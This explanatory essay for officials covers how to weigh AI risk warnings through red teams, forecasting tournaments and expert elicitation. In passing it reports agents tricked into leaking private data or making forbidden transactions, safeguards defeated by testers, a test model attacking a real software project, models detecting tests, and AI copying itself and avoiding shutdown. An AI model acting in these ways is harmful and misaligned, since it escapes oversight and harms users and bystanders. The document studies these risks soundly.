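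An AI ministry could repeat the mistake in either direction. A red team of Eliezer Yudkowsky's colleagues would give it the strongest case for alarm, and a team of Nvidia engineers would give it the strongest case against. Either report might be worth reading, as long as the ministry remembered that it had commissioned one side of an argument and also asked someone to attack the report.

After terrorists blew up an airliner over Lockerbie in 1988, the US Federal Aviation Administration formed a red team that tried to get weapons and imitation bombs past airport security. Bogdan Dzakovic, one of its leaders, told the 9/11 Commission in 2003 that the team had succeeded up to 90% of the time and that managers had done little about it. The 90% is his own figure, and it is a maximum rather than an average. But the Office of Special Counsel, which handles complaints from federal whistleblowers,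 reported that year that an investigation had found gross mismanagement of the red team and a substantial danger to the public.

It is uncertain whether listening to the team would have prevented the attacks of September 2001. The hijackers seem to have relied largely on short knives, and the rules then allowed passengers to carry blades under four inches long, so better screening for guns and bombs might not have stopped them. The testers had shown that airport security was failing, but they hadn't predicted how someone would exploit it. Their managers had no obligation to answer them in public.

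### Assigned and sincere dissent

If an office doesn't want outsiders, asking one of its own staff to argue the other side is better than having no critic. In a 1986 experiment, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had groups of business students recommend a strategy for a company. Groups in which some members had to criticise the proposal made better recommendations than groups that tried to agree. Members of the groups that tried to agree were happier with their decisions, which may help explain why people in offices like to work that way.

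Sincere disagreement seems to work better than assigned disagreement. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth et al., 2001) compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups that had someone assigned to dissent. The sincere dissenters prompted more original thinking, even compared with role-players who believed what they were arguing. In a related experiment, Nemeth's team found that people facing an assigned critic tended to think up more reasons for the view they already held. They may have felt that they had heard the other side and could stop worrying.

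Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reached a similar result in 2002 with about 200 employees and managers, who chose what further information to read about a business decision. Groups whose members genuinely disagreed chose a more balanced selection, and assigning a critic helped less. In a 2006 study, Schulz-Hardt's team found that disagreement improved group decisions even when nobody had started with the right answer. So a campaigner who is wrong about AI might still help an office think better about it.

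The experiments gave small groups short tasks with no careers at stake. An assigned critic in a laboratory has perhaps half an hour, whereas a red team may have weeks and access to restricted documents, so the results don't show that professional red teams fail. They do suggest that a department reviewing a warning should look for someone who already doubts the official view before it picks a junior colleague to pretend to doubt it. Team B's members were sincere, and that was not enough, so the department also needs people who disagree with one another.

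### Public and government tests of AI

Tests of AI systems are easier to open to outsiders than secret intelligence, because anyone who can type can take part. At the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas in August 2023, 2,244 people, including college students with no security training, tried in 50-minute sessions to make eight language models produce false, biased or otherwise harmful answers. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that helped organise the event, later analysed more than 17,000 of the conversations and found that many successful attempts looked much like ordinary use, so people could run into the same faults by accident. The models are long out of date, but the result is still a good reason to include non-specialists, because a security engineer may not think to ask the confused question that a worried parent would.

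*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a larger contest, held in spring 2025, that tested agents rather than chatbots. Members of the public made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break their rules in 44 realistic situations. More than 60,000 succeeded, for example by getting an agent to open private data or carry out a forbidden financial transaction.

Governments also employ specialists for this work. The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models, often before release, and reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to defeat one model's protections against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. Companies can therefore make misuse much harder, but a minister shouldn't accept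 a claim that any of these systems is impossible to misuse.

Testing can also put people who aren't involved in it at risk. In July 2026, a model in one of the institute's own tests attacked a real software project. A department that commissions a red team should ask how the testers will contain the system and who can stop the test.

### What a result is worth

In the 2025 contest, about 3.3% of attempts to break an agent succeeded. The failure rate among ordinary users should be much lower, because they aren't all trying to break the agent. But a determined attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 3.3% chance, 100 attempts would give about a 97% chance of at least one success. The contest established that these failures can happen, but to estimate how often they will, an official would also need to know who will use the agent, how many of them will attack it, and how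 often.

A clean result is harder to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has a serious fault. If the red team would find such a fault 40% of the time and finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 38%. If the team would find it 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 9%. Both teams would hand in the same report, saying they found no serious fault.

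Officials can get some idea of how good a red team is by planting known faults and counting how many it finds, much as Anthropic did when it gave a model a concealed goal. But the planted faults need to resemble the ones people are worried about, which is difficult if nobody knows what those look like. Finding no faults is even weaker evidence of safety if the model detected that it was being tested.

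Warnings about machines far more capable than today's are the hardest to test because there is no system to attack. A red team can still look for flaws in a company's reasons for expecting to control such a machine. If it shows that those reasons are unsound, officials can no longer rely on them for reassurance, but they still don't know how likely the disaster is.

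## Forecasting tournaments

A red team can show that a system could fail, but officials also need to know how likely the failure is and when to expect it. A forecasting tournament can help with both, because it asks people for the probability that an event will happen by a set date and scores their answers. The organisers score a philosopher and a laboratory director the same way, so a tournament can also help officials decide whose forecasts deserve attention.

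### Turning a warning into questions

Nobody can directly score Dario Amodei's warning that AI agents could be capable of seizing large parts of the internet by September 2027, because the agents might have the ability and never use it. An official has to find an event that would be more likely if Amodei is right, then set a closing date and choose a source for deciding whether the event happened. For example, the official could ask, "By 30 September 2027, will a national cybersecurity agency confirm that AI agents ran without permission on the computers of at least ten organisations at the same time?"

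The official should also write down how likely the event is if the warning is true and how likely it is if the warning is false, because a "yes" wouldn't prove the warning true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the event is 60% likely if Amodei is right and 10% likely if he is wrong. A "yes" would multiply the odds that he is right by 6, and a "no" by about 0.44. If nobody can think of an event for which the two percentages differ much, a tournament won't help with that warning.

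The wording of a forecasting question matters a great deal. A good model is Good Judgment Open's *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020), which set a date of 20 March, named the WHO as the source and offered five ranges, the highest being more than 200,000. The organisers still had to add a note in February, when the WHO changed which cases it counted. The same site's *How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus (COVID-19) will the World* (2020) was less well designed. It covered deaths by 1 June, but its top range was "more than 5,500", so someone who expected 6,000 deaths would have given the same answer as someone who expected 300,000. The world passed 5,500 deaths by 15 March.

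The information needed to score a forecast can also become unavailable. In a survey about 2025, forecasters gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of how dangerously persuasive its models were. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, OpenAI then dropped the category, so nobody could score the answers.

### Scoring and pooling the answers

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For *N* yes-or-no questions it is the average squared error:

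Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and being certain and wrong every time scores 1. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Some tournaments add up the squared errors for both "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.)

Forecasters can't expect to improve their scores by exaggerating. Lower scores are better, and someone who believes an event is 70% likely has an expected score of 0.21 if they say 70% and 0.30 if they say 100%. In general, a forecaster who believes the probability is *q* but states *p* has an expected score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

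Organisers usually pool forecasts by taking the average or median. Suppose one forecaster says 90% and another 50%, and the event happens. Their scores, where lower is better, are 0.01 and 0.25, an average of 0.13, but their pooled forecast of 70% scores 0.09. If the event doesn't happen, their average score is 0.53 and the pooled forecast scores 0.49. The pooled forecast can still score worse than the better forecaster, but nobody knows beforehand which one that will be.

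Some organisers then "extremize" the pooled forecast, pushing it towards 0% or 100%. One way is to square the odds, which turns 70% into about 84%. This makes sense if each forecaster is cautious because they have seen only part of the evidence, and the others have seen different parts. If they have all seen the same evidence, extremizing makes the pooled forecast overconfident.

### From Tetlock's experts to superforecasters

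In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, which made him wonder what "expert" meant (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 specialists in politics and economics, and published the results as *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. The specialists barely beat informed non-specialists, and simple extrapolation of past trends beat both.

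Tetlock's non-specialists were largely professionals forecasting outside their own subject, and undergraduates did much worse than both these professionals and the specialists. His work therefore supports listening to experts from adjacent fields, but gives little support to ignoring knowledge altogether.

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began a four-year forecasting tournament on geopolitical and economic questions. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) describes how Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers entered a team of online volunteers and won. Each year they picked out the most accurate 2%, called them superforecasters, and put them in teams. A superforecaster is someone with a record of unusually accurate scored forecasts, usually without special training in the subject. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*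 reports that 83% of the volunteers were men and 57% had postgraduate training, so they were not representative of the public.

The research consultancy Arb found no support for the common claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secrets by 30%, and judged it mistaken (*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022). The 30% figure came from the best of about twenty methods of combining forecasts, and that method used thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters. When volunteers and analysts both traded in prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, the volunteers did about as well as the analysts. A simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. Arb found only one study that compared a crowd of skilled forecasters with a crowd of specialists, and the forecasters won by about 3%.

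A representative of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, replied that most of the research Arb reviewed didn't include superforecasters, and that using both groups gives the best results. This is a fair reply, but a more modest claim than the one that made superforecasters famous.

### Scored forecasts of Covid-19

All these groups could forecast the same event, Covid. On 20 February 2020, superforecasters gave a 3% chance that the WHO would report more than 200,000 cases a month later. Winton Centre's *New blog* notes that they saw no reason to change this after two weeks. By 13 March they had raised it only to 13%, according to Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020). The total passed 200,000 within a week of the March forecast. If the question is scored as yes or no, the February forecast has a squared error of 0.94 and the March forecast 0.76.

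The March forecasters gave too little weight to the possibility that the daily increase in cases would grow, although the commentary published with their forecast mentioned it. The WHO had counted 125,288 cases, about 7,000 more than the day before. At that rate the total would have stayed under 200,000, but the daily increase was growing. This is only one question, and people remember it because the forecast went badly.

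Specialists in disease modelling were better at anticipating how bad the pandemic might get. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, pooled forecasts from 41 of them over 13 surveys from February to May 2020. On 16 March, the day Richard Epstein predicted about 500 American deaths, the pooled forecast gave a 45% chance of more than 250,000 by the end of the year, and the reported total was 336,802. The pooled central estimates, between 150,000 and a little over 250,000, were too low, but the reported total fell within the forecast range in all five surveys that included the question. The pooled forecasts were more consistently accurate than any individual's, although at least one specialist usually did better on any given question.

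Specialists who answered alone did less well. In April 2020, for *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked British experts and members of the public for forecasts to the end of the year. Each person also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true figure.

| | Experts | Most numerate quarter of the public | Whole public sample | Outcome |
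|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast of UK deaths | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| Median forecast of UK infections | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 | About 6.4 million (estimated) |
| People whose range contained the death toll | 36% | 16% | 10% | 75% if well calibrated |

The experts were mostly statisticians and modellers recruited through social media, so they may not resemble the scientists who advised ministers. They were badly overconfident, but their forecasts were still much more useful than the public's. An official who had doubled the width of every expert's range would have been closer to the truth than one who dismissed the experts for being wrong.

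By 2021 forecasters had more data. Codi, Luk and colleagues (2022), in *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures*, pooled forecasts from two public websites. The pooled forecasts were often more accurate than computer models at predicting one to three weeks ahead. But *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* cites studies from Germany, Poland and Britain in which pooled human forecasts were more accurate than the models for cases and less accurate for deaths. So on a health risk, pools have generally done better than individuals, and specialists better than the general public, with no clear winner between specialists and skilled generalists.

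### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tetlock and others at the Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on much larger dangers in 2022. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some questions concerned the next two years and others the end of the century. The organisers wanted to learn whether the two groups could persuade each other, and whether good short-term forecasters tend to hold particular views about the long term.

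Participants first forecast alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they then joined groups made up of only superforecasters or only experts. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined teams argued again and resubmitted their answers. In the last stage, participants could read another team's reasoning and revise once more. Because nobody could collect a prize after human extinction, the organisers paid for persuasive arguments and accurate guesses about what other participants would say, among other things.

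Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the overall results, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* gives the figures for AI and the definitions. A catastrophe was defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left.

| Median forecast by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
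| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |

The groups disagreed most about AI, and four months of argument changed few minds. When the organisers asked the superforecasters to suppose that AI as capable as people arrived by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction rose only to 1%, which suggests their estimates were low not just because they expected AI to stall.

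The experts' 3% figure is hard to interpret for several reasons. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, wrote that he had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the participants he met, and that 59 questions had spread the debate too thinly. He saw only part of the tournament, but it would still be a mistake to treat 3% as the consensus of AI scientists.

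The superforecasters' 0.38% is also uncertain because answers can depend on the format in which people are asked to give them. In a separate survey, the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when researchers asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. People used to handling probabilities should be less affected by the format, but even a much smaller effect would exceed the difference between 3% and 0.38%.

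Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm their existing beliefs when no result could prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and they overestimated how worried others were. This fits that explanation, but also a sincere belief that AI will change slowly at first and then very quickly.

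### What happened by mid-2025

By the middle of 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, counting each part separately. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

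Individual participants in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-changing quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a great deal, but even the median did not beat the trend rule.

Change was slow except in AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to each of AI's achievements, and the squared error if that achievement is treated as a yes-or-no question.

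| AI result | Superforecasters | Squared error | Experts | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |

Both groups had similarly bad Brier scores on the olympiad question, but the experts had given the result 3.7 times as much probability. When rare events matter, as they do for warnings of disaster, an official should look at that ratio as well as the score. The logarithmic score, which McAndrew and Reich used for Covid, is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so if an event happens, a forecast of 0.1% is penalised much more than one of 1%.

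The experts' forecasts about AI were more accurate than the superforecasters' because the experts expected more change, but the same tendency made their forecasts less accurate on other subjects. They expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. Officials can't tell from the overall scores which group to believe about a new technology, because expecting more change makes forecasts better on some subjects and worse on others.

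The researchers also found that the correlations between people's scores on the 38 questions and their estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero. So an official can't use the short-term results to choose between the risk estimates of 3% and 0.38%. The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will by then agree that AI with general human-level ability exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

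### Who has predicted AI best since then?

Superforecasters had underestimated AI before. From 2021 to 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran an experiment comparing several groups' forecasts of AI scores on tests like MATH. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters missed by the widest margin. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

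More recently, superforecasters have caught up with the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In April and May 2026 it asked when AI would beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100. If it does happen, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The experts' middle range ran from 2039 to 2065, so the three-year difference means very little.

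The panel also forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a skilled person would take, that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. Experts said 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (October 2026) compared these groups over 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, that experts had underestimated it less, and that AI company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. This conclusion supports his own 2025 argument that AI might match people by 2030, though he also lists his misses. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by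 the end of 2027, but by his account, it seems to have solved one in September 2026. The median AI researcher in a December 2024 survey had expected that around 2054.

Most of Todd's figures agree with their sources, but his ranking and his claim about "almost everyone" are less well supported. He says AI scored 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI gives 40.7%. He also says most people expected three-hour tasks by the end of 2026 and that AI reached that level in April. That is close, but METR's result came in May and had passed only the public's median forecast. On the same question, superforecasters were slightly ahead of experts, and superforecasters expected eight-hour tasks by 2028, while experts expected them by 2030. Todd's ranking therefore describes older forecasts better than recent ones.

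Todd's revenue comparison also needs adjusting. He says superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and that the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Later reports give a lower figure for OpenAI, about $50 billion at the end of November according to Fortune. With the roughly $65 billion Todd gives for Anthropic in September, the total is still well over $90 billion, so the forecast was too low.

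The main exception to "almost everyone" is a group of 421 people who forecast AI progress in 2025 for a newsletter called AI Digest. Most were early in their careers, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI above 10%. Epoch AI found that their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, almost exactly right. Their forecasts were too low on a hacking test (62% forecast, 82% actual) and too high on a programming test (88% forecast, 80.9% actual). They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

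Worried people can therefore forecast AI's abilities well. But within that group, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. The group also forecast AI's effects, which matter more for officials, less accurately than its test scores. It underestimated both AI companies' revenue and how much models could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

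### Harms that nobody can score in time

If humanity reaches the year 2100, the 3% forecast will have a squared error of 0.0009, and the superforecasters' 0.38% forecast will have a squared error of about 0.00001. The likelihood ratio would favour the superforecasters by only 1.03, so the outcome should not change anyone's view of which forecast was better.

The usual reply is to score early indicators instead, meaning events in the next few years that would make the distant harm more or less likely. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this approach in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI, and published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, initially gave a median 0.1% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.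 Eleven worried experts, whom the project's funder and other effective altruists had recommended, began at 25%.

The two sides spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. The sceptics' final estimate was 0.12% and the worried group's was 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so the remaining gap probably wasn't due to a failure to listen. Some of the worried participants who changed their estimates attributed the change to governments' growing interest in AI after the release of GPT-4, rather than to anything the sceptics had said.

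One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would discover that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the answer would, on average, reduce a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Early indicators are useful to officials, but waiting for one to settle the disagreement probably won't work.

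The exercise was still useful because it showed where the groups disagreed. Both thought AI would very probably outperform people at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100. They differed on what would follow. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were fairly close. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery. One sceptic said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Officials choosing a policy may find that both groups would accept some of the same precautions.

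The two groups also wanted different evidence. Sceptics gave little weight to long theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would shift their views. The worried group cared more about whether research on controlling AI succeeded. A ministry therefore needs forecasting questions about both dangerous behaviour and control research. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would be a good reason to ask the same 22 people the old questions again.

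Organisers can also ask for conditional forecasts, such as how likely a certain harm is within two years if a model passes a certain test. METR (2025) asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how far AI would speed up its own development, and how that would affect society, under several hypothetical test results. Organisers can score a conditional forecast only if the condition comes true, but a government can use the forecasts to identify in advance which test results should worry it.

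### Who writes the questions, and what everyone misses

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. Questions that resolve this soon produce a track record while the same minister is still in office, and they let forecasters learn from their mistakes. They can also lead organisers to ask about whatever is easy to measure. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) makes the general objection that real problems lack the clear limits of tournament questions. A tournament about an automated benefits system could score forecasters on predicting how many claims the system processes but leave out how many people it wrongly cuts off.

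Even specialists in forecasting can misinterpret forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an early report from its AI panel after readers noticed that it had treated guesses about what other panellists would conclude as probabilities of the event itself.

One remedy is to have the person who gave the warning write half the questions and a critic write the other half, with both agreeing on the wording before anyone forecasts. For example, claimants and caseworkers would think of questions about a benefits system that no forecaster would. Splitting the questions this way won't help with a danger that neither side has imagined, so an office should allow new questions during the year.

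Pooling forecasts cancels only errors that point in different directions. If ten superforecasters all say 3%, as they roughly did in February 2020, the pooled forecast is also 3%, and extremizing it by squaring the odds lowers it to 0.1%. Other good forecasters also missed the pandemic. Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* points out that the stock market reached a record high on 12 February. When forecasters agree, officials should check whether they relied on different evidence, and should keep the outliers' reasons on file.

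AI may make tournaments much cheaper. According to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) found professional forecasters still slightly ahead in a spring 2026 tournament. With AI forecasters, an office could now ask hundreds of small questions about a warning instead of five.

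Alexander cautions that nobody yet knows how well these systems handle conditional questions, the kind officials most need for distant harms. The systems may also make the same mistakes as one another more often than people do, since many rely on a few similar models. Those models come from the companies that many of the warnings are about, so a ministry that uses them should keep some human forecasters on the same questions and compare their forecasts with the systems'.

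## Structured expert elicitation

Forecasting tournaments can't score predictions about many dangers, because nothing will happen soon enough to test them. An official can still ask people for probabilities, but the rule for combining their answers can change the result fivefold, and the choice of whom to ask can matter even more. Structured expert elicitation sets the procedure in advance. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, trace the first attempt to standardise it to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in 1975 documented how it had questioned its experts and let other scientists review the process. The experts disagreed widely, so somebody had to decide how to combine their answers.

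Structured expert elicitation suits questions that scientists could answer in principle but not in practice, such as how poisonous a new substance is to people. It wastes effort when someone can look up the answer, and it doesn't help when nobody has any relevant knowledge.

### Delphi

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe the usual steps:

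1. The organisers send every panellist the same briefing and questions.
2. Each panellist privately gives an estimate and writes down the reasons for it.
3. A facilitator circulates a summary of the answers and reasons without names, including the reasons behind unusual answers.
4. The panellists revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the answers settle.

The summary that panellists see between rounds leaves out names, so they can't tell whether an argument came from a Nobel laureate or a campaigner. This helps an outsider with a good argument. But the summary also shows what the majority thinks, and a panellist who lowers an estimate from 40% to 5% may have learned something or may just be tired of disagreeing with the others. Organisers should therefore keep the first-round answers.

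A three-round study typically takes three to four months, and some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour. One assessment of five American nuclear plants involved several hundred experts and took several years.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses it for AI. Panellists first investigate the question alone and give a private estimate. They then discuss these estimates as a group, which lets them find out whether they understood the question the same way and what evidence the others have. Each panellist then gives a second private estimate, and the organisers combine those without requiring the panellists to agree.

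For each quantity, panellists give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. Suppose a caseworker thinks a program wrongly stops between 10 and 40 payments a month, with a best guess of 20 and 60% confidence in the range. To compare panellists' ranges, analysts usually stretch them all to the same confidence level. To reach 90%, they multiply the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by 90/60, which turns the caseworker's range into 5 to 50.

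In an open discussion, an outsider can explain a point that a written summary might garble. Participants can also see who holds senior positions, so a facilitator may want the most senior people to speak last.

### The classical model

Delphi and IDEA panels usually give every member's judgment equal weight. In 1988 Roger Cooke, a risk analyst then at Delft University of Technology, and two colleagues proposed giving more weight to people who did well on test questions, an approach that became known as the classical model.

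Panellists answer the questions the official cares about and test questions from the same field. The organisers know the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the panellists don't. A question about the population of Venice would be a bad choice because it tests general knowledge. For each question, panellists give a median and a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

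Analysts first score accuracy. If someone's ranges are honest, about one true value in ten should fall outside them. With ten questions, a well-calibrated person has a 7% chance of three or more misses, a 1% chance of four or more and a 0.2% chance of five or more. That probability is, roughly, the person's accuracy score. (The full score also checks whether the true values fall evenly above and below the medians.)

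They then score how informative the ranges are. If someone says that between 3% and 90% of a population has been exposed to a hazard, an official learns very little. A range of 5% to 10% is much more useful, if it is right. The weighting rule multiplies the two scores:

weight of person *i* = (*C*ᵢ × *I*ᵢ) / Σ(*C* × *I*), or 0 if *C*ᵢ is below a cut-off

Here *C* is accuracy, *I* is information, and the sum covers everyone above the cut-off. Analysts choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions. The table uses invented people and the simplified accuracy score.

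| | Misses out of 10 | Accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor of public administration | 4 | 0.013 | 1.5 | 0.019 | 6% |
| Benefits adviser with no degree | 1 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 94% |

The adviser gets nearly all the influence because the formula has no term for degrees or job titles. Narrower ranges can't make up for the professor's misses, because in real studies information scores usually differ by a factor of about three, while accuracy scores can differ by a factor of thousands or more.

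The same rule would take influence away from a confident outsider who missed half the test questions. But it can give someone who knows little, and admits it with wide ranges, more weight than a knowledgeable specialist whose ranges are somewhat too narrow. Luck also matters with only ten questions, since a well-calibrated person who happens to miss three would score 0.07 instead of 0.65.

### One panellist in ten says 40%

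Suppose nine panellists put the chance of a disaster at 1%, one puts it at 40%, and the organisers have no test scores.

| Rule | Result | When it is defensible | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | The 40% may be a mistake or an attempt to sway the result | The result is the same if the dissenter says 2% or 99% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.5% | All ten are competent and hold different pieces of evidence | A single answer of 0% makes the result 0% |
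| Arithmetic mean | 4.9% | Any of the ten could be right and nobody can tell who | One person can raise the result by exaggerating |

To get the 1.5%, the organisers convert each probability to odds, multiply the ten odds together and take the tenth root:

((1/99)⁹ × 2/3)^(1/10) ≈ 0.0154, or a probability of about 1.5%

Taking the arithmetic mean makes sense if each panellist is equally likely to have the right picture of the world. If nine out of ten panellists put the chance of disaster at 1% and the tenth puts it at 40%, the overall chance is then 9/10 × 1% + 1/10 × 40%, or 4.9%.

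The geometric mean is more consistent when new evidence arrives. Suppose an incident happens that everyone agrees is ten times more likely if the disaster is coming than if it isn't. The geometric result rises to 13% whether the organisers update the pooled figure or ask each panellist to update and then pool again. With the arithmetic mean, updating the pooled figure gives 34%, but pooling the panellists' updated estimates gives 17%. The figures differ because updating the pooled 4.9% also treats the incident as evidence that the dissenter was right, whereas averaging the updated estimates still gives the dissenter only a tenth of the weight.

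The rule for combining the experts' answers can decide the policy. If the disaster would cause a loss of 1,000 units and a precaution costing 30 would prevent it, the expected loss without the precaution is 10 units at a probability of 1%, 15 at 1.5% and 49 at 4.9%. Only an official who uses the arithmetic mean, 4.9%, would pay for the precaution. The office should therefore choose the rule before it sees the answers.

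An expert panel's report should include the full spread of estimates. If nine of ten experts put a risk at 1% and the tenth puts it at 40%, the mean is 4.9%, the same as if all ten had said 4.9%. Officials who see the spread know to contact the dissenter, who may have misread the question or may have seen a document that the others haven't. The median can hide even more disagreement, because it would still be 1% if four of the ten said 40%.

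Organisers can also hide disagreement between experts by averaging the ends of their ranges. If one expert expects 0 to 10 deaths and another expects 90 to 100, the averaged range is 45 to 55, which both consider unlikely. Colson and Cooke (2017) report in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that this kind of averaging failed a standard test of accuracy in 18 of 33 studies.

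### Does weighting people by performance work?

Those 33 studies were professional uses of the classical model between 2006 and March 2015, for clients such as the British government and the US Environmental Protection Agency. Each had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions. According to Colson and Cooke's 2018 review, fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, so an official who picks one expert at random will probably get someone overconfident or otherwise badly calibrated.

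Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of 33 studies when Colson and Cooke scored both on the same questions used to set the weights. That is an easy test, so they also set the weights using 80% of the questions and scored both methods on the remaining 20%. Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand.

The advantage of performance weighting came from narrower ranges. On the questions held back, the performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their accuracy score was only about 75% as high. An official who mainly fears being caught by surprise could reasonably prefer equal weights.

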